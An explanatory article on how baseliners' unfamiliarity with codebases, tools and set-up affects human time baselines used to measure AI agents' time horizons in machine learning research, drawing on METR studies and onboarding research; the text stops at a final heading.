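# Codebase familiarity and onboarding costs in human baselines for machine learning research

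## What do recruited baseliners not know when they start?

A human baseline is the time people take or the score they reach on a task, which researchers compare with the result of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Evaluators now use human baselines mostly to judge AI agents, which are AI models with tools that let them run commands, edit files and work on a task over many steps. In machine learning research, a task might be to speed up a training script or find out why a model has stopped improving. The people who attempt it, called baseliners, are usually contractors whom the evaluator hires. They know the field but first see the code when the clock starts, whereas most working researchers spend their days on projects they have known for months or years.

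Comparisons between AI systems and people are usually considered fair when both work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for such comparisons, proposes giving people the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools as the AI system, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Research engineering needs specialists instead, since hardly anyone in such a sample could write code for a graphics processor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, covers the number of baseliners, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them and how their test differed from the AI's. But even with the same qualifications, instructions and tools, one person can start out knowing the codebase much better than another because they have worked on the project before.

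### Two ways of taking a baseline

An evaluator can fix the result and measure the time, or fix the time and measure the result. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and what risks follow, has done both. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined three of its task sets:

- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is likeliest to contain a password.
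- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, from one minute to 30 hours long.
- RE-Bench has seven open-ended research engineering tasks, all rated at eight hours. In one, the baseliner writes a fast routine for a graphics processor. In another, the baseliner uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one.

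On HCAST, baseliners worked towards a fixed target score, with a bonus for reaching it and another for reaching it faster than other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours instead of two and a half. On RE-Bench, baseliners instead had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours became the mark for an agent to reach. "Eight hours" is therefore the time budget, not a measurement of how long anything took.

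Ramp-up time is the part of an attempt spent on instructions, code, tools and machines before productive work is possible. It adds minutes to an HCAST result and lowers a RE-Bench score. METR tried to exclude it from SWAA, because the usual set-up adds seconds to tens of seconds and some SWAA tasks take less than two seconds. METR's own staff did the SWAA baselines in a purpose-built web application, which started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it at the answer. METR then puts all three task sets on one scale, although each treats ramp-up time differently.

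Another drawback of fixing the result is that only successful attempts yield a time. Kwa and colleagues excluded failed attempts from their time estimates. Baseliners often failed for reasons that don't apply to agents, such as boredom, and the pay scheme gave them a reason to abandon a slow task for a more profitable one. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and the times that remain are probably too short. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises the same objection and adds that most attempts effectively ended at the eight-hour mark. Unfamiliarity has the opposite effect, making the times longer, and nobody has worked out how much the two biases offset each other.

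### From human times to a time horizon

METR condenses these results into one figure for each agent. The time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which an agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues first reduced every attempt by an agent to success or failure, and then fitted a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

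Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives $h$ and $\beta$ for each agent. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is $\sigma(0)$, or one half. Equivalently, the odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$. An agent with a one-hour horizon and, for simplicity, a $\beta$ of 1 has a two-thirds chance of success on a half-hour task, one third on a two-hour task and one ninth on an eight-hour task.

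The horizon measures difficulty in human time, not in how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Because difficulty enters the formula only through $t$, an hour that a baseliner spends looking for the right file raises the horizon as much as an hour of hard thinking.

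The curve also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time $t$. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though the assumption held fairly well elsewhere. Within that 2-to-30-minute range, a baseliner's time is therefore a poor guide to how hard a task will be for an agent.

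Few of the longest tasks have measured human times. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who estimates the human time for such a task has to decide how much the imagined person already knows.

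### Four things a newcomer may lack

Kwa and colleagues define context, in a footnote, as information that experienced employees use to complete a task but that is not in the task description or known to most outside experts. Their example is the maintainer of a software package, who can guess a bug's cause from earlier bugs, find it in the code quickly, and use knowledge of the organisation's priorities to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. People are high-context or low-context depending on whether they have this kind of knowledge about the particular project.

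Context in this sense covers much of what a newcomer lacks, but other gaps can also slow a newcomer down. A baseliner may be new to the task's instructions and submission format, the codebase, the tools and computing environment, or the history of the research question. To tell these apart, suppose a team trains a small language model, and its prediction error jumps whenever a run resumes from a saved checkpoint. The task is to find and fix the bug and bring the error below a set value within eight hours. A contractor and a member of the team start the task at the same time.

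| | Contractor at minute zero | Project member at minute zero |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and submission format | Has to read them | Has to read them too |
| Codebase | Knows how training code usually looks, but not which of three data-loading files this run uses | Knows which file is in use and which parts nobody has touched for a year |
| Tools and computing environment | Knows the standard machine learning libraries, but has never seen the team's job queue | Can start a five-minute test run from memory |
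| History of the question | Knows the common causes of such a jump | Remembers that a colleague rewrote the data loading last month, and that the team has already ruled out the learning rate |

A competent contractor will suspect that the checkpoint leaves out part of the optimiser's state, that the learning-rate schedule restarts from the beginning, or that the model sees the same data twice. The contractor has to test these possibilities one at a time in unfamiliar code, while the project member remembers last month's rewrite and checks it first. If the rewrite turns out to be fine, the project member has lost an hour to a false lead that the contractor never had. Both start out equally familiar with the instructions, though a contractor who has done other tasks in the same format may be ahead.

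The codebase and the history clearly count as context under the footnote's definition. The instructions don't, because the task description supplies them, though reading them still takes time. Some tools also count as context, such as the team's own job queue, but knowing a standard library is part of general expertise.

According to Elizabeth Barnes, a co-author of METR's 2025 paper, the human times are meant to represent a new hire, contractor or consultant who has all the relevant background knowledge and already knows the core frameworks, tools and techniques, but has no experience of the particular task, codebase or research question. The idea is that an agent is in a similar position, because it has probably absorbed most of the general background in training but has not seen the project. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk on METR's measurements, compares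 the baseliner to a skilled engineer in the first day or week on a job.

Recruited baseliners do not always know the tools and methods that Barnes's reference human would know. Contractors asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a tool for tracking data files and processing steps) and "what is bootstrapping again?" (a standard statistical resampling method) when METR gave them some issues from one of its own repositories. The agents that Kwa and colleagues tried on the same issues had this technical knowledge but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. A recruited baseliner and an agent may therefore both be new to a project but lack different knowledge.

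An altered HCAST task supports the same conclusion. The original task is to find a fact in a folder of documents. METR replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and made the question vaguer about where to look. The baseliners' time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, while the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%. With the original wording, o1 had often searched for the exact name "AR report", failed to find it because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. This is a single task, and the wording and the names changed together, but it shows that a person's difficulty in finding things can be a poor predictor of an agent's.

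Other benchmarks use different reference humans. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes from large open-source projects, assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the codebase. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI help. METR's baseliners on RE-Bench were allowed to use AI tools. Hours of human work from these sources are therefore not interchangeable.

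### Why evaluators choose self-contained tasks

Evaluators limit the newcomer's disadvantage mainly by choosing tasks that need little context. Kwa and colleagues wanted units of work that a person can reliably finish within a time limit, and these usually need much less context than a typical task in the middle of a larger project. If the instructions and starting files contain everything necessary, the evaluator can check that the task is possible, which METR did by having at least one person complete each of its tasks. A program can then score the result. METR also cites fairness, since neither the agent nor the baseliner has to guess at things only an insider would know.

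Cost must be a major factor too. In a January 2026 note for METR (2026) on the 2025 paper's limitations, one of its main authors recalls that task construction and baselining were both very expensive, and that the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result. Baseliners who first had to join a project would cost far more. An eight-hour attempt also leaves no room for onboarding, the longer process by which a new member acquires a project's context. Kwa and colleagues point out that junior software engineers often need weeks of it before they contribute anything of economic value.

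Self-contained tasks omit much of what makes an experienced researcher fast. METR lists earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with existing code, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a person with little or no context could do in two hours. On the issues from METR's own repository, which weren't designed to be self-contained, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

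According to the January note, the suite also has no tasks that involve a back-and-forth with a human, so there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who does the whole job alone. Kwa and colleagues also scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as hidden scoring criteria or a changing environment. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

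The research group Epoch AI makes a related objection, that real tasks are bundled together and hard to separate. Becker gives the example of a person who can do both A and B, and an AI that can do A faster but cannot do B. If B depends on knowing how A was done, handing A to the AI may save less time than it seems, because the person has to reconstruct context they would have gained by doing A themselves.

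## How much of an attempt goes on getting oriented?

Baseliners spend much of their time on things other than the problem itself, even on tasks METR designed to need little context. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines to see how people used their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding.

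Kwa and colleagues treat reading time as a fixed overhead unrelated to the task's difficulty. If reading takes 5 minutes, a task that needs 5 minutes of actual work is recorded as 10 minutes, and one that needs 20 is recorded as 25. The longer task then looks 2.5 times as long as the shorter one instead of 4 times. On an eight-hour task, the same 5 minutes would be about 1% of the total.

Orientation may still matter a lot on long tasks. A research engineering task comes with a training script, data and a scoring program, which take longer to understand than a paragraph of instructions. Kwa and colleagues give no breakdown for eight-hour research tasks, so we don't know how much longer. Their fifty recordings are also a small sample of the more than 800 baselines in their paper. They don't explain how they picked the recordings or how many were of short tasks, and they had no recordings of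 insiders doing the same work.

Without insiders for comparison, it's hard to tell how much of this time comes from unfamiliarity. The port-forwarding example has little to do with the codebase, since a maintainer who hadn't used the command for a year would have to look it up too.

### How much do people read when they know the project?

Working developers also spend much of their day reading. The largest field study here is by Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, who followed 78 professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks. Software on the developers' computers logged mouse and keyboard activity over 3,148 working hours, on seven projects. It then sorted the time into four categories:

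| Activity | Average share of working time |
|---|---|
| Comprehension (reading code or documents, inspecting output, pausing to think) | 57.62% |
| Navigation (searching, browsing files, following links) | 23.96% |
| Editing | 5.02% |
| Other | 13.40% |

The share of time spent on comprehension ranged from about 52% to 64% across projects. Xia and colleagues counted any pause between one second and five minutes as comprehension, reasoning that a developer who has stopped typing is thinking. Some of that thinking is presumably about what to write next, so the shares may be too high. The researchers checked the software against four hours of video from each of two developers, who labelled their own activity, and the shares differed by at most 0.23 percentage points.

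Other measurements vary a lot. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) reports a median of 50% over 34 code changes, with wide variation between them. Xia and colleagues cite an earlier controlled experiment with ten people that gave about 35%, and a study of 18 people, most of them students, that gave 70%. The result also depends on the definition of understanding, since Xia's data would give about 82% if navigation were included.

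A baseliner who spends half the attempt reading is not necessarily at a disadvantage, because insiders have to read too. Unfamiliarity adds only the reading that someone who knew the project could have skipped, and none of these studies measured that. Subtracting all reading time from a human baseline would make it far too short.

Xia and colleagues found one clear newcomer, who logged 96 hours over the two weeks, compared with a median of 37.4. This developer explained that they were new to the team and working long days to get to know the project. Xia and colleagues removed them from the analysis as noise. They had also excluded two new projects when choosing which to study, so their averages mostly describe developers who already knew their projects.

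This may explain an odd result in the same study. Five of the ten developers interviewed said unfamiliarity with the business logic was one reason understanding code takes so long, and one called it very common among people who have just joined. But the researchers attributed none of the 200 sessions they examined, each with more than 20 minutes of comprehension, to this unfamiliarity. The causes they found included missing or thin comments (46% of sessions), repeated web searches (42%), and missing or unclear documents (40%), all of which can also slow down someone who knows the project well.

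The 58% may not apply to machine learning research, for two reasons. The logging software didn't monitor command-line tools, which these developers rarely used but many machine learning researchers use all day. The study also dates from 2018, before AI coding assistants. In METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), researchers labelled screen recordings of work on 74 issues. Developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, checking the AI's output and waiting for it. RE-Bench baseliners could also use AI tools, so their time may have shifted in the same way.

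### How long do newcomers take to reach normal output?

*Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, by Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, reports that new employees take weeks or months to become as productive as existing staff. The researchers used records from eight Microsoft product groups with several thousand developers. For each new hire, they measured the time until the first check-in (a change to the main version of the code) and the time until the person matched the median output of existing staff. They call the second period ramp-up, though it is closer to onboarding.

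Microsoft keeps the exact times confidential, so only relative figures are public. New hires caught up with existing staff first on the number of check-ins, then on lines changed, and last on files changed. Depending on the product group, they caught up on check-ins after 32% to 45% of the longest ramp-up time in the study, and on files changed after 68% to 100%. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that changing many files takes a broader understanding of the system. If they are right, a baseliner may do fairly well on a task confined to one file and still be far from ready for one that spans a project.

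Previous jobs didn't seem to help much. The median time to a first check-in was about 20% longer for mid-level and senior hires than for entry-level ones. Managers may have given the experienced hires harder first tasks, which the data can't rule out. But the longer time also fits the idea that people have to learn a particular project by working on it, however good they are. In a survey that 411 recent hires completed, respondents said that already knowing the languages and tools did shorten their ramp-up. They blamed delays before the first check-in on poor documentation, waiting for access and permissions, and setting up their computers.

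*Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5* (He, Shen and Zhang, 2023) describes Google's research on the same process. According to a summary in DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, researchers surveyed more than 3,000 new engineers and looked for measures in the company's logs that matched how far along the engineers felt they were. Active coding time per line of code and the number of lines submitted worked reasonably well for groups, but not for individuals. By these measures, the move to remote onboarding during the pandemic slowed new engineers by three to six weeks. That figure covers only the added delay, but the whole process must be long for a delay of that size to be possible.

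Smaller interview studies give similar lengths of time:

- New hires often needed a few weeks to create their first pull request (a proposed code change), as *Please Turn Your Cameras On* (2020) found among developers who joined remotely. Some people from industry may manage it in the first week.
- A participant in *Charting a Path to Efficient Onboarding* (2024) put the average time before people start contributing at about a month.
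- An experienced developer in *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) felt confident after one month and in full control after two. Interviewees there thought that people with little work experience generally needed at least another month.

None of this directly measures how much unfamiliarity with a codebase slows a baseliner on an eight-hour task. New hires also attend training, sort out their benefits and sometimes move to another country, and their early output depends on what work they are assigned. A baseliner on a self-contained task needs only a small part of what a new employee learns.

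Baseliners who work alone are worse off in one respect, though, because they have nobody on the project to ask. They may have to work out from the code what a colleague could explain in two minutes. New hires at Microsoft said that having a mentor and asking questions helped them get up to speed, and engineers at Google named finding someone with the right expertise as one of their three main difficulties.

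### How long does it take to get machine learning code running?

In machine learning research, another problem is that other people's code often doesn't run at first. It may depend on old versions of libraries, a particular graphics processor or a dataset that has moved. The best human measurements come from Storks, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Reproducibility For All*. They asked each of 93 students on an introductory natural language processing (NLP) course to reproduce the results of one of three published papers, using its authors' code. The students reported how long they took to download and set up the code, data and other software.

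The research team needed about two hours of set-up for each paper. The students took from under an hour to nearly 30 hours, with a median above two hours for each of the three papers. *Reproducibility Beyond the Research Community* (2022), an earlier report on this work, gives a median close to the team's two hours, though some students took more than 12. A typical beginner was therefore not dramatically slower than the researchers, but the slowest beginners took many times longer.

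Skill explained little of the variation in set-up time. Storks and colleagues asked students about their experience with Python and PyTorch, a machine learning library, and how well they understood two standard types of model. None of these measures alone accounted for more than 18.5% of the variance. Scores on a multiple-choice test of how well students understood the paper had no significant relationship with set-up time. When the students described what had held them up, 38 responses mentioned missing details about which software versions to install, 27 mentioned data or other files that were hard to get, and 16 mentioned bugs already in the code.

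Evaluators often have only a few attempts per task, so if set-up is part of the attempt, one person who happens to lose an afternoon to a library problem can noticeably change the human baseline. Recruiting more skilled people won't necessarily prevent this, and METR's use of the geometric mean only partly corrects for it.

The students' times could be higher or lower than those of recruited baseliners. Most were graduate students new to the field, whereas METR's baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average. But the students' code was unusually easy to work with. Storks and colleagues had considered 24 papers and could accurately reproduce only three within their limits on time and equipment. They had also taught the students to use the university's computing cluster in an earlier assignment, so the set-up times leave out most of the time needed to learn a new cluster.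 The complaints about permissions at Microsoft suggest that this does take time, but none of these studies timed it separately.

Benchmark designers can also exclude the tasks that take longest to set up before they record any human times. The experts who prepared tasks for *SUPER* (2024), a benchmark on running code from research repositories, had instructions to skip any task that needed more than an hour of installing software and resolving version conflicts, and to stop and ask after four hours on a task. These are sensible limits on cost, but they favour repositories that are easy to set up.

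Set-up is difficult for agents as well. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) call it "often the primary barrier" to reproducing and building on published work. They gave five AI models the papers and code for 51 research projects, each with a fresh virtual machine and between 10 and 60 minutes to get a chosen experiment running. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 51.0% of the projects, and on 52.0% of the 25 in AI and machine learning. Wang and colleagues wrote a working set-up script for every project, so every task was possible. They don't report how long the scripts took to write, which would have been a useful human comparison.

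Even when the code works, running it can take much longer than preparing it. *MLDev* (2021), which describes a tool for managing experiments, reports that moving one published experiment into the tool took five hours of work and about forty hours of training and testing. This is a single case, and the five hours included writing new configurations, but it shows why a false start can waste many hours, because a mistake in the set-up may only be discovered after a long run.

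Many evaluators avoid most of these problems by doing the set-up themselves. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on work from real researchers' sessions, supplies a GPU, the dataset and a fixed set of installed packages. METR's HCAST baseliners worked in the same ready-made environment as the agents, through a platform called Vivaria. People working in a prepared environment should spend hardly any of the attempt on installation, but they still have to find out what is there and how to use it.

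### Which of these costs does a timed attempt include?

Some kinds of orientation have to be repeated more often than others. A researcher learns to use PyTorch once and benefits for years. Learning a codebase helps with every later task in that project, but reading a task's instructions helps only with that task.

| How often | Examples in machine learning research | What a single timed attempt includes |
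|---|---|---|
| Once per person | Learning a programming language, standard libraries, how clusters work, or the evaluator's platform | Little, if the evaluator recruits people with the right skills. Reminders, gaps in knowledge and a first encounter with the platform still take time |
| Once per project | Getting access, installing the software, learning which files matter and what the team has already tried | Whatever part the task requires, minus any set-up the evaluator has done |
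| Once per task | Reading the instructions, finding the relevant code, working out how to submit | All of it |

METR's 50 recordings mostly concern the first and last rows of the table. Reading instructions is part of getting oriented to the task, and looking up port forwarding is a brief refresher on something the person had learned before. The Microsoft and Google studies don't separate getting oriented in a new project from getting oriented at a new employer. The students' set-up work was largely specific to the project, and they would not have had to repeat it for a second experiment with the same code.

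Project costs are where a single attempt differs most from ordinary work, because a baseliner has no later tasks over which to spread them. Let $w$ be the productive work in a task, $a$ the orientation that everyone needs for it, and $c$ the total cost of getting to know the project. For someone who does $n$ similar tasks there, the average cost per task is

$$w + a + \frac{c}{n}$$

A baseliner who does one task takes $w + a + c_1$, where $c_1$ is the part of the project knowledge that this task requires. (Both formulas leave out costs per person, and assume that both people do the productive work equally fast.)

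For example, suppose a task takes 6 hours of productive work and 20 minutes of orientation. A baseliner also needs 2 hours to learn the relevant part of the codebase, and so takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. A project member once spent 80 hours learning the whole project and has since done 200 such tasks, which adds 24 minutes per task and brings the member's total time to 6 hours and 44 minutes. But an evaluator who timed the member on this task would record only 6 hours and 20 minutes, because the member had learned the project before the task began.

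Both measured times are valid, but they measure different things. The baseliner's time is closer to how long an outsider brought in for one job would take. The member's time is how much work one more task adds for a team that has already finished onboarding. The average time per task over the life of a project lies between the two in this example and depends on how many tasks the person stays for.

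Many benchmark tasks use a project that exists only for the benchmark. Nobody has spent months with the code, and there may be no second task that uses it, so it is hard to separate the time spent learning the project from the time spent understanding the task. To measure the time spent learning the project, an evaluator needs a real codebase and people who already know it, as METR had for the issues from its own repository.

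## How much faster are people who already know the codebase?

METR has timed insiders and newcomers on the same work in one of its internal repositories. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (bug reports or change requests) that METR's staff had to resolve anyway. METR also tried AI models on the issues, and because the repository was internal, the models could not have seen the answers in training. One issue covered two unrelated changes, so the researchers split it, which made six tasks.

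METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept, took to resolve issues. It also had outside contractors attempt the issues. Maintainers then scored the solutions by hand, as if reviewing pull requests. A solution got 1.0 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial blemishes, 0.25 if it needed small changes before merging, and 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework. Scoring by hand let METR include issues whose solutions a program couldn't check.

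| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 | 16.2 | 76 min |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | no time | – | – | – |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant of the task) | 1.0 | 13.8 | 64 min |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | no time | – | – | – |
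| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

Issue 1 consists of an error message. A data pipeline stage draws a plot but can't save it, apparently because the folder doesn't exist. The fix is tiny for anyone who knows how the pipeline works. The message seems to come from DVC, the tool that contractors had to ask about, so a newcomer may first have to learn what a "stage" is and how to run one.

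Issue 11 is a request for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer already knows what each file is for and can write the comments in under five minutes, while a newcomer has to read the files first. The task is otherwise easy, so it is probably the clearest example here of how much time familiarity saves.

Issue 8 is harder. The only information in its text is that the "hierarchical bootstrapping" does not reweight runs. Bootstrapping estimates how uncertain a result is by recomputing it on many random resamples of the data. METR samples groups of related tasks, then tasks within each group, then runs, which are single attempts at a task. It also gives less weight to tasks from large groups. A resample can contain a different number of tasks from each group, so the original weights presumably no longer fit. None of this background is in the issue. The contractor worked on it for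 almost two hours, and the maintainers would still have asked for changes before merging the work.

Maintainers were also better at judging other people's solutions. When METR tried having contractors score them, the contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%, compared with 88% to 91% for maintainers. Contractors took an average of 8 minutes per solution and maintainers 3.5. This 2.3-fold difference is much smaller than the one for the repairs themselves, perhaps because a reviewer can start from code that is already in the right place.

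### What the "5 to 18 times" figure rests on

Kwa and colleagues' range of 5 to 18 times comes from comparing maintainers' and contractors' times on only four tasks. The maintainers took 35 minutes in total and the contractors took 356, about ten times as long.

Some of these ratios are uncertain. The lowest, for Issue 8, comes from a solution that wasn't ready to merge, so a finished one would have taken longer. The contractor on the second part of Issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task. The maintainers' times are all multiples of five minutes, which suggests rounding, and this can change the ratio a lot for short tasks. The repair of Issue 1, recorded as five minutes, would have a ratio of 27 if it took three minutes and under 12 if it took seven.

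The maintainers differed from the contractors in more than familiarity. They work for METR, which hired them for this kind of analysis, whereas the contractors' question about bootstrapping suggests that the contractors had less general expertise. Selection probably favoured the maintainers too. In most teams the person who knows a piece of code best takes the issues about it, and whoever wrote the issue may have worked out the cause before timing began.

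Even people who are equally new to a task vary widely in how long they take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recomputed METR's time horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With so few contractor times, one unusually slow or fast person could easily double or halve a ratio.

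Despite these caveats, the true effect is probably not zero. A five-minute job took more than an hour in all three cases, and differences between individuals alone would rarely produce that. But the experiment didn't measure how much the gap would shrink after the same contractors had spent a month on the project.

The extra time varied much less than the ratios. Contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than maintainers on every task, or 80 on average. Adding 80 minutes to each maintainer's time predicts contractor times of 85 minutes for each of the five-minute tasks and 100 for Issue 8, all within about a quarter of an hour of the actual times. Multiplying the maintainer's time by 12, roughly the geometric mean of the four ratios, predicts four hours for Issue 8, more than double the time the contractor spent.

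The two rules give very different estimates for longer tasks. If a task takes an insider eight hours, the first rule, which adds a fixed time, predicts 9 hours and 20 minutes for a newcomer, while the second, which multiplies by a ratio, predicts 96 hours. Forecasts that multiply or divide by the ratio therefore rely on an assumption these data don't support. The evidence for adding a fixed time is also weak, because Issue 8 is the only task that separates the two rules and its contractor never finished. The extra time probably grows somewhat with the length of the task, since a longer task usually involves more of the codebase.

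A small check on SWE-bench Verified also fits the idea that unfamiliarity with a codebase adds a largely fixed amount of time. The benchmark's time estimates assume some familiarity with the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors new to the code attempt four fixes estimated to take less than 15 minutes. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, exceeding the estimate on three of the four. On two fixes estimated to take one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, which was within the estimate. This is only six tasks, and the estimates are guesses about an imagined engineer, not measured times.

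### Do insiders' or newcomers' times predict what agents can do?

Kwa and colleagues ran three AI models from 2024 on the same issues and found that the models' success fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. In a rough calculation with $\beta$ again set to 1, an agent with a horizon of $h$ minutes has a chance of $h/(h+t)$ of succeeding at a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The model o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, so its chance on a task that takes a maintainer five minutes would be 39/44, or 89%. If the same task were timed at a contractor's 81 minutes, the chance would be 33%.

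Averaging over the four tasks with both times gives the following predictions:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Predicted from maintainer times | Predicted from contractor times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 56% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 min | 79% | 25% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 39 min | 83% | 31% | 0.43 |

The contractors' times predict all three models' average scores better than the maintainers' times do, although an average score on METR's marking scale is not quite the same as a success rate. Neither set of times predicts scores on individual tasks well. o1 averaged 0.875 on Issue 1 and 0.85 on the second part of Issue 9, but 0 on Issue 11, which took maintainers no longer than those two tasks. No model completed Issue 11 in about 30 attempts. All three models scored 0 on Issue 8 and on both tasks that have no contractor time.

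The match may also be partly a coincidence, since the contractors didn't know the tools and the models lacked the project's wider context. If METR had recruited contractors who used DVC every day, the human times might have been much shorter and the match worse, because the models' results would not have changed.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that time horizons may correspond better to the work of low-context people than to that of high-context people. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that they should have gone further and concluded that low-context people are the wrong comparison, since most software development is high-context work.

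### Does familiarity change how much AI helps?

METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested how much developers who already know a codebase gain from an AI assistant that is new to it. Its 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average and had each contributed about 1,500 changes. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Because the trial included no newcomers, it can't show how much faster insiders are than newcomers.

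Each developer listed real issues that they wanted to resolve and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, issue by issue, whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they reported their own working times and usually recorded their screens. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The quantity of interest was the relative change in completion time:

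$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

A negative $S$ means that AI saved time. METR estimated $S$ at +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so the tasks took longer with AI. The developers had expected −24%, and afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. The raw averages differed by more, 34%, but the issues with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. METR corrected for this by using the developers' forecasts as a measure of difficulty.

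METR examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, one of which was the developers' familiarity with their projects. Before starting each issue in the second half of the study, developers rated their experience with that type of task from 1 to 5, and rated how much they would need documentation or web searches. AI slowed them down more on issues where they had a lot of experience and on issues they could resolve mostly from memory.

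The developers' comments to METR are consistent with this. One said that on a specialised part of the code which they alone maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time, estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Developers with long experience of a project could still be unfamiliar with parts of it. Cursor found one developer a helper function for tests in their own codebase that they hadn't known existed.

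Developers also complained that the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, which recruited baseliners also lack. One compared it to a new contributor and said it didn't pick the right place to make edits. Another knew that a particular line had to stay for an odd case of backwards compatibility, and found such things very hard to explain to the model.

METR calls the evidence from the ratings moderate, and it should be treated with caution. The study was too small for reliable comparisons between subsets of tasks. The first rating also measured familiarity with the type of task rather than the codebase. A developer can know a project well without ever having written a Git hook, so the result may show that AI helps less with familiar skills rather than with familiar code. Every participant was an expert on a large, mature project, so comparisons across projects can't separate the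 effect of familiarity from the effects of the code's size and age.

METR also points out that two earlier experiments, in which people worked on artificial tasks without deep knowledge of a codebase, found time savings of 21% and 56%. That fits the familiarity explanation, but those tasks were also simpler. Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, warned in a reply against picking out any single cause and guessed that several factors contributed. The programmer Simon Willison reprinted the reply in a July 2025 post on *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Willison accepted the point but still found the developers' deep understanding of their repositories the most striking factor.

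AI tools may narrow the gap between newcomers and insiders in human baselines. If an assistant can find the right file or explain an unfamiliar tool, it saves a newcomer time on things an insider already knows. The contractors' extra 64 to 93 minutes might overestimate the delay for a baseliner with a current AI system. The trial didn't test this because it had no newcomers.

Agents working alone on these projects had trouble with some of the same unwritten requirements. In early tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation and important tests or broke the project's style rules. For a later update, METR (2025) built a working environment for each task so that agents, like maintainers, would not have to install anything first. These environments did not supply the project's history, and METR was concerned that the issue descriptions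 might not contain enough context for an agent to succeed.

### What the 2026 follow-up could establish

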